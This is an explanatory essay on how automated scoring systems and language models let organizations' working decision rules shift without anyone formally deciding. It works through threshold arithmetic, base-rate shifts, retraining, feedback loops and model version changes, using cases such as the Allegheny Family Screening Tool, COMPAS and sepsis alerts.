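# How delegating to AI lets organizations change their rules without ever deciding to

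## What does it mean for an organization to change a rule without deciding to?

Large organizations decide large numbers of cases. A welfare agency rules on claims, a social media company rules on posts, and a police force decides which faces in its files resemble a suspect's. Each has a written rule, which is the standard it has formally adopted in a law, policy or manual, and an operating rule, which is the standard its decisions actually follow. The two have never matched perfectly. But when an organization hands part of the work to software, the operating rule comes to depend on things that few people would think of as rules, such as a cut-off number or the old records a model learned from. These can change without anyone choosing a new standard. They can also stay the same while the law or the world changes.

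A hypothetical benefits office handles 10,000 housing claims a year. Its manual lets staff suspend a payment only when they have good reason to think that the claimant has misstated their income, and nobody has edited that page in three years. A program sorts the claims first. It collects tax and payroll records, and a statistical model scores each claim from 0 to 100 by how closely it resembles past cases of misstated income. The threshold for action is 70. If a claim scores 70 or above, the program flags it and suspends the payment, and an officer reviews the file within five days. The pipeline is this whole process, from the incoming records through the model to the suspension and the officer's review.

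In the first year, 500 of the 10,000 claimants had misstated their income. The base rate, which is the share of all cases that have the property the system looks for, was therefore 5%. The program flagged 400 of the 500 and missed the other 100, which are false negatives. It also flagged 380 people whose figures were correct, which are false positives. So only about half of the people flagged had misstated their income. Most of the people flagged were self-employed traders.

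Three years later, thanks to a clearer application form, only 200 people misstate their income, a base rate of 2%. Short contracts have meanwhile become more common in the town, and irregular pay is one of the patterns that raise a claim's score. The program still catches 160 of the 200, or four in five, but it now also flags 640 honest claimants, most of whom have two or three part-time jobs. A manager who watches only the total sees flags rise from 780 to 800 and has no cause for alarm. Yet only one in five of the people whose payments the office now suspends has misstated their income, and the office is suspending a different kind of person. Its operating rule has changed, even though nobody has changed the manual or the threshold.

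### What deciding requires

It would be odd to say that the office decided to do this. A stricter definition of "decide" than the usual one helps explain why. An organization decides to change a rule when someone with authority over the rule knowingly changes it and records the change with reasons. This is a working definition, not a legal test.

Authority here means more than access. A technician who can type a new threshold into a settings page has no authority to decide how strong a suspicion must be before a family loses its rent money. The person deciding must also know that the rule itself is changing. A director who signs off on a "quarterly model refresh" knows that the software is changing but may not realize that the standard is changing too. Someone can knowingly change a rule without recording it, but without a record, nobody else can later confirm that the change was deliberate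 or dispute the reasons for it.

One could object, with some justification, that the office chose all this when it bought the software. If the director knew and accepted that the model would respond to changes in the local job market, then the director chose a procedure under which the rule could change. But no one was ever asked to approve the odds of one in five. The objection is stronger when the result was easier to foresee.

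An organization may also notice a rule change only after it has happened. Suppose an analyst shows the director the 640 honest claimants, and the director leaves the program as it is. From that day the director is responsible for the new standard, even though nothing in the software has changed.

### Four situations

An undecided change is a change in the operating rule that nobody with authority over the rule knowingly chose. The spread of short contracts is the purest example, since nobody at the office did anything. It would also be an undecided change if an engineer at the supplier retrained the model on newer data and this doubled the number of part-time workers with suspended payments. The engineer would have retrained the model on purpose, but without authority over who loses benefits and probably without knowing that retraining could affect it.

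Now suppose the director wants savings, orders the supplier to lower the threshold from 70 to 60, and explains why in an internal memo, but the office doesn't tell the claimants. This is an unpublished decision, because someone with authority knowingly chose the new rule. From outside it looks just like an undecided change, since more suspension letters go out while the manual stays the same. The remedy is for someone to disclose the decision, while an undecided change needs someone to notice it.

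A temporary exception that is never ended starts out as a proper decision. Suppose that during a winter backlog the director gives officers forty days for their reviews instead of five, for six weeks, and a technician changes the software's settings to allow it. Two years later the limit is still forty days, though nobody decided to keep it past the six weeks.

In the last situation, the written rule changes but the software does not. Parliament raises the amount that claimants may earn before they must report it, and the office updates its manual, but the program still compares every claim with the old limit. The change was fully decided but has no effect, so the office suspends people for not reporting earnings that they no longer have to report.

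### Older accounts of the same problem

This kind of change predates machine learning. Political scientist Jacob Hacker's *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004) used the term "policy drift" for changes in a policy's operation or effect that occur without significant changes in its structure. Most American social programs had survived attempts to cut them since the 1970s, yet they covered a shrinking share of the risks people faced because work and family life had changed. A simpler example is the minimum wage, which loses value every year if the law does not tie it to inflation. *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker, 2020) sharpened the definition so that it covers only cases where outside circumstances change a rule's results while the formal rule and its interpretation stay the same. The benefits office and its short contracts fit this definition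 closely.

Hacker attributes much drift to people who block updates to a rule, though he allows that some is wholly inadvertent. In 1974, for example, Congress passed ERISA, a law on workplace benefits, with a clause that hardly anyone noticed at the time. It barred states from regulating health plans that employers finance directly. Companies rushed to set up such plans, and from then on they and their allies needed only to stop Congress from revising the clause. Galvin and Hacker add that drift can also happen without blocking, when lawmakers lack the votes for an update or put other business first.

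This makes drift hard to prove. *Reassessing Policy Drift* (Waddan, Béland and Rocco, 2015) points out that inaction is difficult to see, so the concept sets a high bar for evidence. The same caution applies to software, where a missing record may mean either that nobody made a decision or that somebody made one quietly.

Automation also produces a kind of change that doesn't obviously fit these categories. Hacker contrasts drift with "conversion", in which people turn an existing policy to new purposes, often by rereading its vaguer terms. When a supplier retrains the benefits office's model, the working meaning of "good reason to think" changes, so this is not drift under the 2020 definition. But conversion requires officials who actively reinterpret the rule, and when the change comes from retraining, there may be no such officials.

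*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how an organization can relax a standard through official decisions without the people involved seeing where those decisions lead. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The presidential commission that investigated put the blame largely on managers, but Vaughan concluded that the decision to launch was a mistake, not misconduct. The O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets, had been coming back from earlier flights with damage that engineers had not expected from the design. Engineers first treated the damage as a sign of danger. After analyzing it, they officially reclassified it as acceptable because a second ring would hold if the first one failed. Vaughan calls this "normalizing" a deviation. The first acceptance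 mattered most because it became the precedent for the next, and each later step looked routine. By mid-1985 there was erosion on every flight, and the engineers took it as confirmation that they understood the joint. Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, gives a short version of the argument.

Vaughan found that NASA's managers had followed every launch decision rule. Before each flight the agency held a four-level review, adversarial and open to all, and the reviewers kept approving the flights. Vaughan's *System Effects* attributes this to "structural secrecy". The upper levels depended on the project engineers for their information, so the seriousness of the problem could get lost on the way up without anyone hiding it. The same chapter finds this pattern again in the foam debris that led to the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. An organization can evidently document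 dozens of decisions about single cases without ever deciding to relax its standard.

The night before the launch is harder to fit into this account. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers at the company that built the boosters advised against launching below 53°F, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F. This looks like a choice made by people with authority who had heard a warning. Vaughan answers that the earlier years had already fixed what counted as an acceptable risk, and that all but two of the engineers agreed that the analysis behind the warning was flawed. Even so, "undecided" describes those earlier years better than it describes the last night.

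Software updates can make this slide happen on a regular schedule. Suppose the benefits office's supplier issues a new model every quarter and tests it only against the previous one, allowing up to 2% more flags each time. After twelve versions, the office could be flagging 27% more claims than it did at the start (1.02 multiplied by itself twelve times is about 1.27), even though every version passed its test. Automatic updates also don't require the meeting and signatures that NASA's engineers needed before every flight.

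In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook describes practical drift, the "slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". He used the idea to complete his explanation of an incident in April 1994, when two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 peacekeepers on board. Almost two years of investigation had found no culprit. The safety researcher Peter Ladkin called Snook's causal analysis "hopeless" in *Comparing reliability predictions with reality* (2025), a message to a specialist mailing list. It is probably safest to treat practical drift as a good description of something that happens in organizations, and to leave open how much of the shootdown it explains.

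Practical drift is slow and starts with what people do on the job, whereas a new version of a model can reach every branch of an agency on the same morning. People who take shortcuts also often know what the manual requires and could admit to the shortcut if asked, but a benefits officer who does exactly what the screen shows has no shortcut to report.

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, found that computers had changed who holds discretion in a bureaucracy. Officials in the Dutch student grant system once knew their applicants and judged them one by one. One department head saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for college. Officials gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The agency brought in its first computers in the mid-1960s, and each automated step forced it to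 standardize the steps before it. By the early 1980s, officials were pressing a button to accept or reject the computer's proposed decision. After a new law in 1986, the computer made the decisions, and a person looked at an application only if the student objected. From 1990, cameras and a central computer similarly replaced police officers who might let a driver off with a warning, and prosecutors could no longer reduce a traffic fine because a road sign had been missing.

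Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion in these agencies passed to the system designers, legal staff and IT experts, who had to settle what vague terms meant before a computer could apply them. The designers of the student grant system, for instance, coded the rules on travel expenses according to one reading, which the administrative court later rejected. Politicians and administrators approved the changes in regulations and the spending on computers along the way, but there was never an explicit debate about whether the transformation was desirable.

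They also credit automation with real benefits, and these are the best argument against treating it mainly as a source of undecided change. A computer is not influenced by things an official might notice through the window, such as who came by car. Research they cite found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them, and that most errors came where the support was incomplete and officials relied on it too heavily. For if-then rules, software can bring the operating rule closer to the written one than any group of officials would.

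But the systems they studied applied rules that somebody had written out. With the travel expenses, a court had a definite interpretation to reject. In the invented benefits office, no line of code marks irregular pay as suspicious. The system learned that association from old investigation files, and neither the director nor the designers wrote it down. To find it, someone would have to count who gets flagged.

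## Where does a rule sit inside an automated system?

When software applies a standard, the standard depends on what the model predicts, which old records it learned from, where the threshold is set, and what happens to a case before a person opens the file, so no single page or line of code contains it. In *Procurement as Policy*, Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) argue that choices at these points are often policy choices. American agencies buy such systems in much the same way as other goods, so they mostly leave these choices to suppliers.

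### From records to a score

A designer first has to choose what the model will predict, and often nobody can observe the thing the agency cares about. Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but no record lists every crime, so designers of risk tools use a new arrest as a stand-in. A judge who reads "high risk of reoffending" is therefore seeing an estimate of the chance of another arrest. Arrests depend on where the police patrol as well as on who breaks the law, and Mulligan and Bamberger point out that American police have historically patrolled communities of color more heavily.

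The designer then picks past cases to serve as examples. COMPAS is a commercial program that estimates whether offenders will commit further crimes. When California considered using it, reviewers found that its data on the state's inmates left out eight groups with potentially greater needs, including inmates with mental health classifications. The hypothetical benefits office also has incomplete data, because its old investigation files cover only claimants whom somebody chose to investigate. If investigators used to concentrate on market traders, the model learned mostly about market traders.

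The type of model also carries assumptions about how the world works. PredPol, a program that forecasts where crimes will happen, uses mathematics from the study of earthquakes. In its model, one crime can set off others nearby, as an earthquake sets off aftershocks. Mulligan and Bamberger question whether every kind of crime spreads this way.

Designers also have to choose between one model for everybody and separate models for different groups. In 2002 the US Department of Agriculture barred several grocery stores that served mainly Muslim East African communities from accepting food stamps. Its software had searched card payments for signs of fraud and found large purchases made minutes apart and many even-dollar amounts. But the customers often shopped in groups of two or three, made few trips because they lacked transportation, and ordered meat by the dollar, sometimes a whole goat at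 a time. The written rule prohibited fraud, but in practice the department also penalized stores for their customers' legitimate shopping habits.

### The costs behind a threshold

A score has no effect until someone chooses the threshold for acting on it. Every choice trades false positives against false negatives, and the data cannot show which error is worse. A short calculation shows what a given threshold implies.

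Suppose the benefits office's model gives a calibrated probability. This means that of all the claims with a score of 0.3, for example, 30% really do involve a misstated income. Let p be this probability, C_FP the cost of flagging an honest claimant, and C_FN the cost of missing a misstated income. If the office flags the claim, there is a 1 − p chance that the claimant is honest, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it leaves the claim alone, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper option when

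p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If missing an overpayment is as bad as wrongly flagging an honest person, the threshold should be 0.5. A threshold of 0.2 makes sense only if a miss is four times as bad as a wrong flag, since 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, and a threshold of 0.9 only if a wrong flag is nine times as bad as a miss. An office that uses 0.2 is acting as if one undetected overpayment were as bad as suspending four honest people's rent money, even if no one there has said so.

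However, the number on the screen is often not a probability, and the office's threshold of 70 does not mean 70%. To find the costs the threshold implies, an analyst would have to look at claims that score close to 70. If one in five of those involves a misstated income, the office is in effect using a probability threshold of 0.2, even though about half of all the people it flagged in the first year had misstated their income.

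The office may also have chosen 70 because it had enough officers to review about 800 files a year. In that case, nobody believed that a miss was four times as bad as a wrong flag, and the ratio followed from the staffing budget. The formula shows what someone would have to believe to defend the threshold, not what anyone intended, but someone could at least ask a director whether they believe it.

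### What the reviewer sees

The same score can lead to different rules depending on what happens next. If the benefits office kept the same model and threshold but continued paying until an officer had read the file, instead of suspending payment first, the officer's judgment would determine who lost money.

Paperwork can also influence a decision. Mulligan and Bamberger give the example of a judge who must explain on the record any departure from a risk score. Disagreeing takes time and exposes the judge to blame if someone they release commits another crime. The law still leaves the decision to the judge, but departing from the score is now harder than following it.

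### Who made these choices?

Sometimes nobody can find out where a rule sits inside a system. A Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis with the help of COMPAS, and he challenged the program's use up to the state's supreme court. Wisconsin does not allow judges to treat gender as a factor in sentencing, but no court in the case could establish how COMPAS used it. The state said COMPAS gave men and women the same assessment and then compared each offender with a group of their own gender. In 2017 the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the US Supreme Court, conceded that the use of gender in such assessments was "a serious constitutional question". But he advised the US Supreme Court not to take the case because it was unclear what COMPAS did with gender, and the court declined it.

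Mulligan and Bamberger found no evidence that Wisconsin ever deliberated about this, and they conclude that the state left it to the supplier. Someone at the company presumably made a choice, but that person had no authority over sentencing in Wisconsin.

They also cite a study in which the legal scholars Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman requested records about six algorithmic programs from 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction supplied its algorithm and details of how it was developed. Some agencies withheld records for reasons such as trade secrecy, but in most cases the agencies' documents showed that they had no access to the algorithm or its design. Most had no record of what problem the model was supposed to solve or what would count as success.

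### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, was the jurisdiction that answered. Since August 2016, its child welfare hotline has used a model to help staff choose which reports of possible neglect to investigate. (State law already requires them to investigate reports of abuse or severe neglect.) The county and the academics who built the tool have published a lot about it, so outsiders can examine its design choices one by one. The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organization, did so with data from the county, and its *The Devil is in the Details* (2023) treats those choices as policy decisions.

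The target has changed once. The first version predicted both whether a court would remove the child from home within two years and whether someone would report the child again after staff had dismissed the first report. Staff saw whichever score was higher. The developers dropped the second prediction from Version 2, which replaced the first version in late 2018. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) explains that they did this because custody disputes, in which people call repeatedly about the same issue, could produce high scores, and because new reports were the most racially disproportionate step in the process.

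The remaining target is still a stand-in for harm. On its web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", but its research review (2024) defines the score as the probability that a judge will order the child's removal. A child can suffer harm without being removed, and a removal partly reflects how the agency behaves. The developers acknowledged this concern and compared the scores with hospital records. Children on high-risk referrals had 1.73 times the odds of a hospital visit for an injury, so the score tracks something beyond the agency's own behavior. The link was weaker for Black children (1.41) than for other children (1.89).

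The developers started with 82,211 records from 2010 to 2014 but built Version 2 from only the 45,801 in which staff had opened an investigation, so that version learned nothing from the reports staff had dismissed.

The developers also had to choose which facts about a family would count. For the first version, they used a cut-off that they called "rather arbitrary". According to the ACLU audit, this cut-off could have determined whether a parent's mental health diagnosis affected the chance of an investigation. Version 2 then dropped public benefits records. Vaithianathan and colleagues say this was because the records had changed over time and no longer matched the data behind the first version. The developers made this change knowingly and published it. But a family's history of receiving welfare stopped counting because of a database problem, and the report includes no view on whether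 it should count.

The ACLU team rebuilt the model without juvenile probation records, which appeared in 27% of referrals of Black households and 9% of others. The standard measure of accuracy, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen child who was later removed above one who was not, fell only from 0.739 to 0.737. This difference was too small to settle whether an old probation record should count against a household, so that was a question of policy.

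The way the tool combines scores matters more. It scores each child from 1 to 20, but staff see only one result for the whole household, based on the highest score. In the ACLU's example, three children in a household score 5, 10 and 18. The household counts as high risk even though the child who was reported scored 5. Under this policy, the tool would have labeled 33% of Black households and 20% of other households high risk. Individual children's scores were spread much more evenly by race.

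If a household scores 18 or more and includes a child under 16, the software selects an investigation by default, though a supervisor can override that choice. Each point on the scale stands for 5% of the older records, so the threshold of 18 is a rank among those records, not a probability. Courts remove fewer than half of the children who get the highest score from their homes.

At the other end of the scale, the software recommends dismissing the report. In April 2019 this applied only if the household scored below 11 and every child was at least 12. By 2024 it applied to scores of 12 or lower if every child was at least 7. A report about a nine-year-old in a household with a score of 12 was therefore left to the screener's judgment in 2019 but dismissed by default in 2024. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says its leadership makes such changes, with input from frontline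 staff and its own data analysis. They look like proper decisions, and the county told the public about them.

The families had less of a say. The county reports holding six community meetings about the project. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) read eight official documents about the tool and found staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge among the participants, but no affected families.

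The best-known evidence on whether the tool has made screening fairer is favorable. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023) found that the tool reduced racial disparities in screening, though two of the paper's three authors helped build the tool. By the county's account of their results, the gap between Black and white children in the highest-risk group fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. This doesn't contradict the ACLU's figures, because Rittenhouse and colleagues compared what staff did before and after the tool arrived, while the ACLU compared the labels that different designs would produce. A tool can improve on earlier human decisions and still contain choices that nobody debated.

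Fortune (2023) reported that the US Justice Department was taking an interest in the tool. A Pittsburgh lawyer, Robin Frank, had filed a complaint for two parents with disabilities who lost custody of their baby. Frank told the ABA Journal that the department opened a formal investigation in February 2023, but the department declined to comment. One of the developers, Emily Putnam-Hornstein, replied that every child welfare risk assessment she knew of considered parents' mental health and substance use. In late October 2026 the county's website still described the tool as in use.

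### When programmers translate a written rule

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Citron found that programmers routinely change the substance of rules when they turn them into code, even though software that follows explicit instructions should be easier to check, because someone can compare the code with the law. The main example is Colorado's benefits system, CBMS, into which programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules between 2004 and 2007. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits that neither state nor federal law authorized.

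These changes were made without a policy decision. The programmers had no authority to make welfare policy and, as Citron says, may not have intended to make any. The system also kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step of a decision, which made mistakes harder to trace. Still, people could eventually count the wrong rules, because there was a law to compare them with.

A written rule can also match the software because the software's limits shaped the rule. Citron cites an account from Massachusetts in which technology specialists talked officials out of benefits policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate.

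### Prompts as rules

With a large language model, staff can paste the policy manual into the prompt, which is the text that instructs the model, and ask it to apply the policy to each case. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla et al., 2025) describes this approach in content moderation. Platforms used to turn their policies into guidelines for human moderators or labeled examples for training a model, whereas a language model can take the policy itself as input. Someone still has to turn the policy into a prompt that works, and the paper lists sensitivity to a prompt's structure and formatting among the main challenges.

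The size of this effect depends on the model and on how researchers measure it. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar et al., 2023) changed only the formatting of prompts and found that accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points on Llama 2 13B, a small model that is now very old. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua et al., 2025) tested seven newer models with twelve prompt templates and found that much of the apparent sensitivity came from crude scoring that marked correct answers wrong when they were phrased differently. The 76-point figure is therefore a poor guide to what an agency should expect today.

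Even when accuracy is stable, a new prompt can change whom a benefits office flags, because two prompts could each get 95% of claims right and still flag different people. Wording can also change the standard directly. Suppose the office replaces its scoring model with a language model and tells it to flag a claim when there is "good reason to think" that the claimant has misstated their income. After a few embarrassing misses, an employee adds "if in doubt, flag the claim". This lowers the threshold, but the director has no number to check, and the manual's own phrase is still in the prompt. To see the effect of the added sentence, someone would have to run both prompts on the same claims and look at the ones where the answer changed.

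## How can a standard move when nobody touches the threshold?

An operating rule can change even when nobody edits the threshold, the prompt or the manual. Leaving aside software that a change in the law has made outdated, this happens in five main ways: the mix of cases shifts, the workload grows, someone retrains the model that produces the scores, the system's own actions shape its next training data, or a supplier replaces a language model with a newer one.

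### Fewer frauds, same filter

Suppose a national agency uses a model to screen 100,000 benefit claims a year. At the agency's threshold, the model catches 80% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If 4% of claims are fraudulent, the model flags 3,200 of the 4,000 fraudulent claims and 4,800 of the 96,000 honest ones, so 60% of flagged claims are honest. If fraud then falls to 1% of claims and the threshold stays the same, the model flags 800 fraudulent claims and 4,950 honest ones, so 86% of flagged claims are honest.

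Only the base rate has changed here, whereas in the smaller benefits office irregular pay also became more common. The model here works as well as before, but the total number of flags falls from 8,000 to 5,750.

In general, let b be the base rate, t the share of frauds that the model catches, and f the share of honest claims that it wrongly flags. Then

share of flags that are correct = (b × t) / (b × t + (1 − b) × f).

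The threshold determines t and f as long as frauds and honest claims keep looking the way they did, but nobody at the agency sets b.

An honest claimant has the same 5% chance of a flag as before, so for some purposes it is right to say that no rule has changed. But a manual that requires "good reason to think" that someone has cheated sets a standard for how likely cheating must be, and that likelihood has changed a lot. Suppose that when the base rate was 4%, one in five claims scoring exactly at the threshold was fraudulent, which is odds of 1 to 4. By Bayes' rule, the odds of fraud for a claim with a given score equal the odds for claims in general, multiplied by how much more common that score is among frauds than among honest claims. The multiplier stays the same, but the general odds drop from 4:96 to 1:99, about a quarter of what they were. The odds at the threshold therefore drop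 to about 1 to 16.5, so only about 6% of those claims are now fraudulent. By the cost formula for thresholds, the agency now behaves as if a missed fraud were more than sixteen times as bad as a wrong flag, up from four times.

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports measurements of one detector on three datasets. In two of them, true cases made up 100% and 82% of the items, and on average about 95% of the detector's flags were correct. In the third, only 10.5% of the items were true cases, and 18% of the flags were correct, almost exactly as the formula predicted. The detector was crude, wrongly flagging 36% of the items without the property. With a better detector, the share of correct flags would have fallen less.

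The base rate can also change for one group but not another. If fraud falls among pensioners but not among students, flags on pensioners become less reliable, even if the model's error rates for both groups stay the same. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) derives this result and adds that a small change in the base rate can have a large effect, especially when the model wrongly flags many people.

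In early 2020, the mix of patients in American hospitals changed within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial program that warns staff about patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The study kept the alert threshold at 6 throughout. Three weeks before each hospital's first COVID-19 case, 9% of patients triggered an alert on a given day. Three weeks after it, 21% did. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients but 43% more alerts. The University of Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020 after nurses reported that they were getting too many.

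Wong and colleagues showed how fast the output of a fixed threshold can change. They did not measure whether the alerts were right, and many of the extra alerts may have been justified, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker.

### Cut-offs that follow the staffing

An agency with enough staff for 8,000 reviews a year may sort claims by score and work down from the top instead of using a fixed threshold. With 100,000 claims, it reviews the highest 8%. If a recession doubles the number of claims and the mix stays the same, it reviews the highest 4%, and 8,000 claims that would have been reviewed a year earlier go through unchecked. Because the recession brought in more claims, the agency now requires stronger grounds for suspicion before it reviews one.

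The score needed to trigger a review can also drop. When fraud fell to 1% in the example above, only 5,750 claims still scored over the old threshold. An agency that filled all 8,000 places anyway would also review the next 2,250 claims on the list, whose scores would previously have been too low.

Kentucky ran a system of this kind in the 1990s. *Is the Threat of Reemployment Services More Effective than the Services Themselves?* (Black, Smith and colleagues, 2002) records where the cut-off fell. A model scored people who claimed unemployment benefits from 1 to 20 by the share of their entitlement they would probably use up. A score of 20 meant 95% to 100%, 19 meant 90% to 95%, and so on. Each local office had to assign people to services such as job-search workshops or training, starting with the highest scorers, until the places ran out. Those assigned had to attend to keep receiving benefits.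 If too few places were left for everyone with the same score, a lottery decided who was assigned.

Between October 1994 and June 1996 there were 286 of these lotteries, at scores ranging from 6 to 19, with a median of 16. So one office could apply the requirement to someone the model predicted would use less than a third of their benefits, while another could exempt someone predicted to use nearly all of them. Most of the variation was between offices. The requirement shortened claimants' time on benefits by about 2.2 weeks on average. Much of that reduction came from people who stopped claiming when they learned of the requirement, before attending anything.

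The economy was strong, however, and the offices selected 83% of all claimants, often because they had room for everyone. Kentucky's officials had also openly chosen to let each office's capacity determine its cutoff. Only the particular cutoffs seem to have been undecided, since it is hard to imagine anyone choosing 6 for one office and 19 for another.

Alabama also scores unemployed claimants. The Alabama Department of Workforce says it recalibrated its model in January 2023, when unemployment was historically low, and removed exclusions based on education, occupation and industry. These changes also made more people eligible for selection, but in Alabama the department had redesigned the model on a known date and for a stated purpose.

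### Retraining and the meaning of a score

What a score means depends on the model that produced it. Suppose one in five claims that score 70 involves a misstated income. After the supplier retrains the model on newer records, only one in ten claims that score 70 does. The threshold in the settings is still 70, but the office now suspends people when a misstated income is half as likely as before.

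Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google warned in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that people often set thresholds by hand and that a model update can make the old number invalid. Resetting many thresholds across many models by hand is slow and error-prone, so they suggested having software recalculate each one from test data. That would preserve a chosen balance of errors, although someone still has to choose the balance.

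The cause can also lie in a system that supplies the model's data. Sculley and colleagues describe a model that uses a signal from another team's system. If that signal has always been slightly wrong, the model will have adjusted to the error, and an unannounced correction can disrupt its results. In the benefits office, this could happen if the tax authority fixed a fault in its payroll records. The records would be more accurate, but the office would start to suspend different people.

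Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how far a score can move. Perspective API rates texts from 0 to 1 for how rude or disrespectful they are, and researchers commonly count anything above 0.5 as toxic. In a collection of about 100,000 short texts, 21,744 scored above 0.5 in 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues resubmitted the same texts in February 2023, only 11,676 did. A website that removed everything above 0.5 would have started publishing nearly half of the texts it used to remove, without changing its own settings. Perspective API's operators announce some updates but warn that scores may change without notice.

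OpenAI similarly warns in the documentation for its free moderation service that it plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously, so customers whose policies rely on the scores may need to recalibrate. Customers who read this can expect the scores to shift, but they won't necessarily know which posts an update will affect.

Sometimes a new version changes the scale so much that the change is obvious. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024) gives 6 as the recommended threshold for the first version of Epic's sepsis model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) used a threshold of 25 for the second version. In that study, at least a quarter of hospital stays reached a score of 13 or more at some point, though only 3.3% involved sepsis. A hospital that had kept the threshold of 6 would have noticed the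 surge in alerts on the first day. The office with the threshold of 70 is worse off because the meaning of its scores changes without such an obvious sign.

### Evidence that the system gathers for itself

Retraining can also create a false difference between groups when the new data come from the system's own earlier flags. Suppose the benefits office has 1,000 self-employed claimants and 1,000 employees, and 5% of each group misstate their income. It investigates 300 of the self-employed and 100 of the employees, picked at random within each group, and finds 15 and 5 misstatements. The supplier then retrains the model on all 2,000 claims and treats every claim that nobody investigated as honest. In these data, 1.5% of the self-employed and 0.5% of the employees have misstated their income, so the self-employed look three times as dishonest even though the true rate is 5% in both groups.

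If the office divides next year's 400 investigations three to one again, the false difference will persist. If it sends all 400 to the self-employed because their record is worse, it will find about 20 misstatements among them and none among the employees, and the data for the next model will support the same mistake even more strongly. An analyst could avoid the error by looking only at the claims that the office investigated, where the rate is 5% in both groups. That works here because the office picked people at random within each group, which a model that picks out the most suspicious claims does not do.

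The best-known account of such a loop is *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and Neville, 2017), which studies software that decides where to send police patrols. Officers record the crimes they come across, and the software uses those records to send them to the same neighborhoods again. The paper's mathematical proof explains why this can continue whatever the true crime rate is. Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, since residents can call from anywhere, but do not remove it. Ensign and colleagues also found that adjusting the data that go into the software can fix the problem by letting it learn the true rate. Because the proof is about a simplified police force, it explains how ordinary use can produce a loop, but not how strong the loop is in any real city.

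Sculley and colleagues distinguish these direct loops from hidden ones, in which two systems affect each other through the world. For example, the benefits office suspends a payment, the tenant falls behind on rent, and a debt agency's software records a bad debt. If the benefits office's model uses debt records, the tenant's score goes up. Each organization may be unaware that the other's software is involved, and a loop that builds gradually is harder to detect.

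Training only on investigated cases does not by itself create a loop. The second version of the Allegheny tool was trained only on such cases, but the records dated from before the tool existed. If the county retrained it on later records, the tool's recommendations would have influenced which families were in the data.

### A new model under the old prompt

An organization that uses a large language model usually rents it from a supplier, which releases new versions every few months. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) gave an early example of how much behavior can change between versions. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June, while the older GPT-3.5 improved. Those models are long obsolete and current ones are far more capable, but recent versions still differ in where they draw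 a line.

In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty models review papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, before the conference made its decisions. Each model rated papers from 1 to 4, and a 3 or 4 counted as leaning toward acceptance. On 183 randomly chosen papers, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, leaned toward accepting 62%. Given the same prompt, Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, leaned toward accepting 10%. The leaning changed from accept to reject on 95 papers and from reject to accept on none. Between two versions of Google's Gemini, the share leaning toward acceptance fell from 68% to 15% on 60 papers. Random variation between runs cannot explain these drops, because running the same version twice on about two dozen papers changed at most five verdicts.

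Guo tried an obvious remedy, writing the standard into the prompt, by stating that about 30% of submissions are accepted and asking for ratings to match. Opus 4.6 then favored 92% of the papers and Opus 5.5 favored 12%. Human reviewers had favored 31% of the same papers.

The newer version's lower ratings came partly from the criticisms it wrote. Guo removed the scores from the written reviews and had each Opus version rate the criticisms alone. Replacing the older version's criticisms with the newer one's lowered the share of favorable ratings by 35 points. The newer reviews listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, against 12 in the older ones, and another model checked a sample of these against the papers and found support for 83%. A conference might well prefer the more thorough reviewer. But a rule that flagged every paper rated below 3 would have caught 4 of 22 papers under the old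 version and 21 of 24 under the new one.

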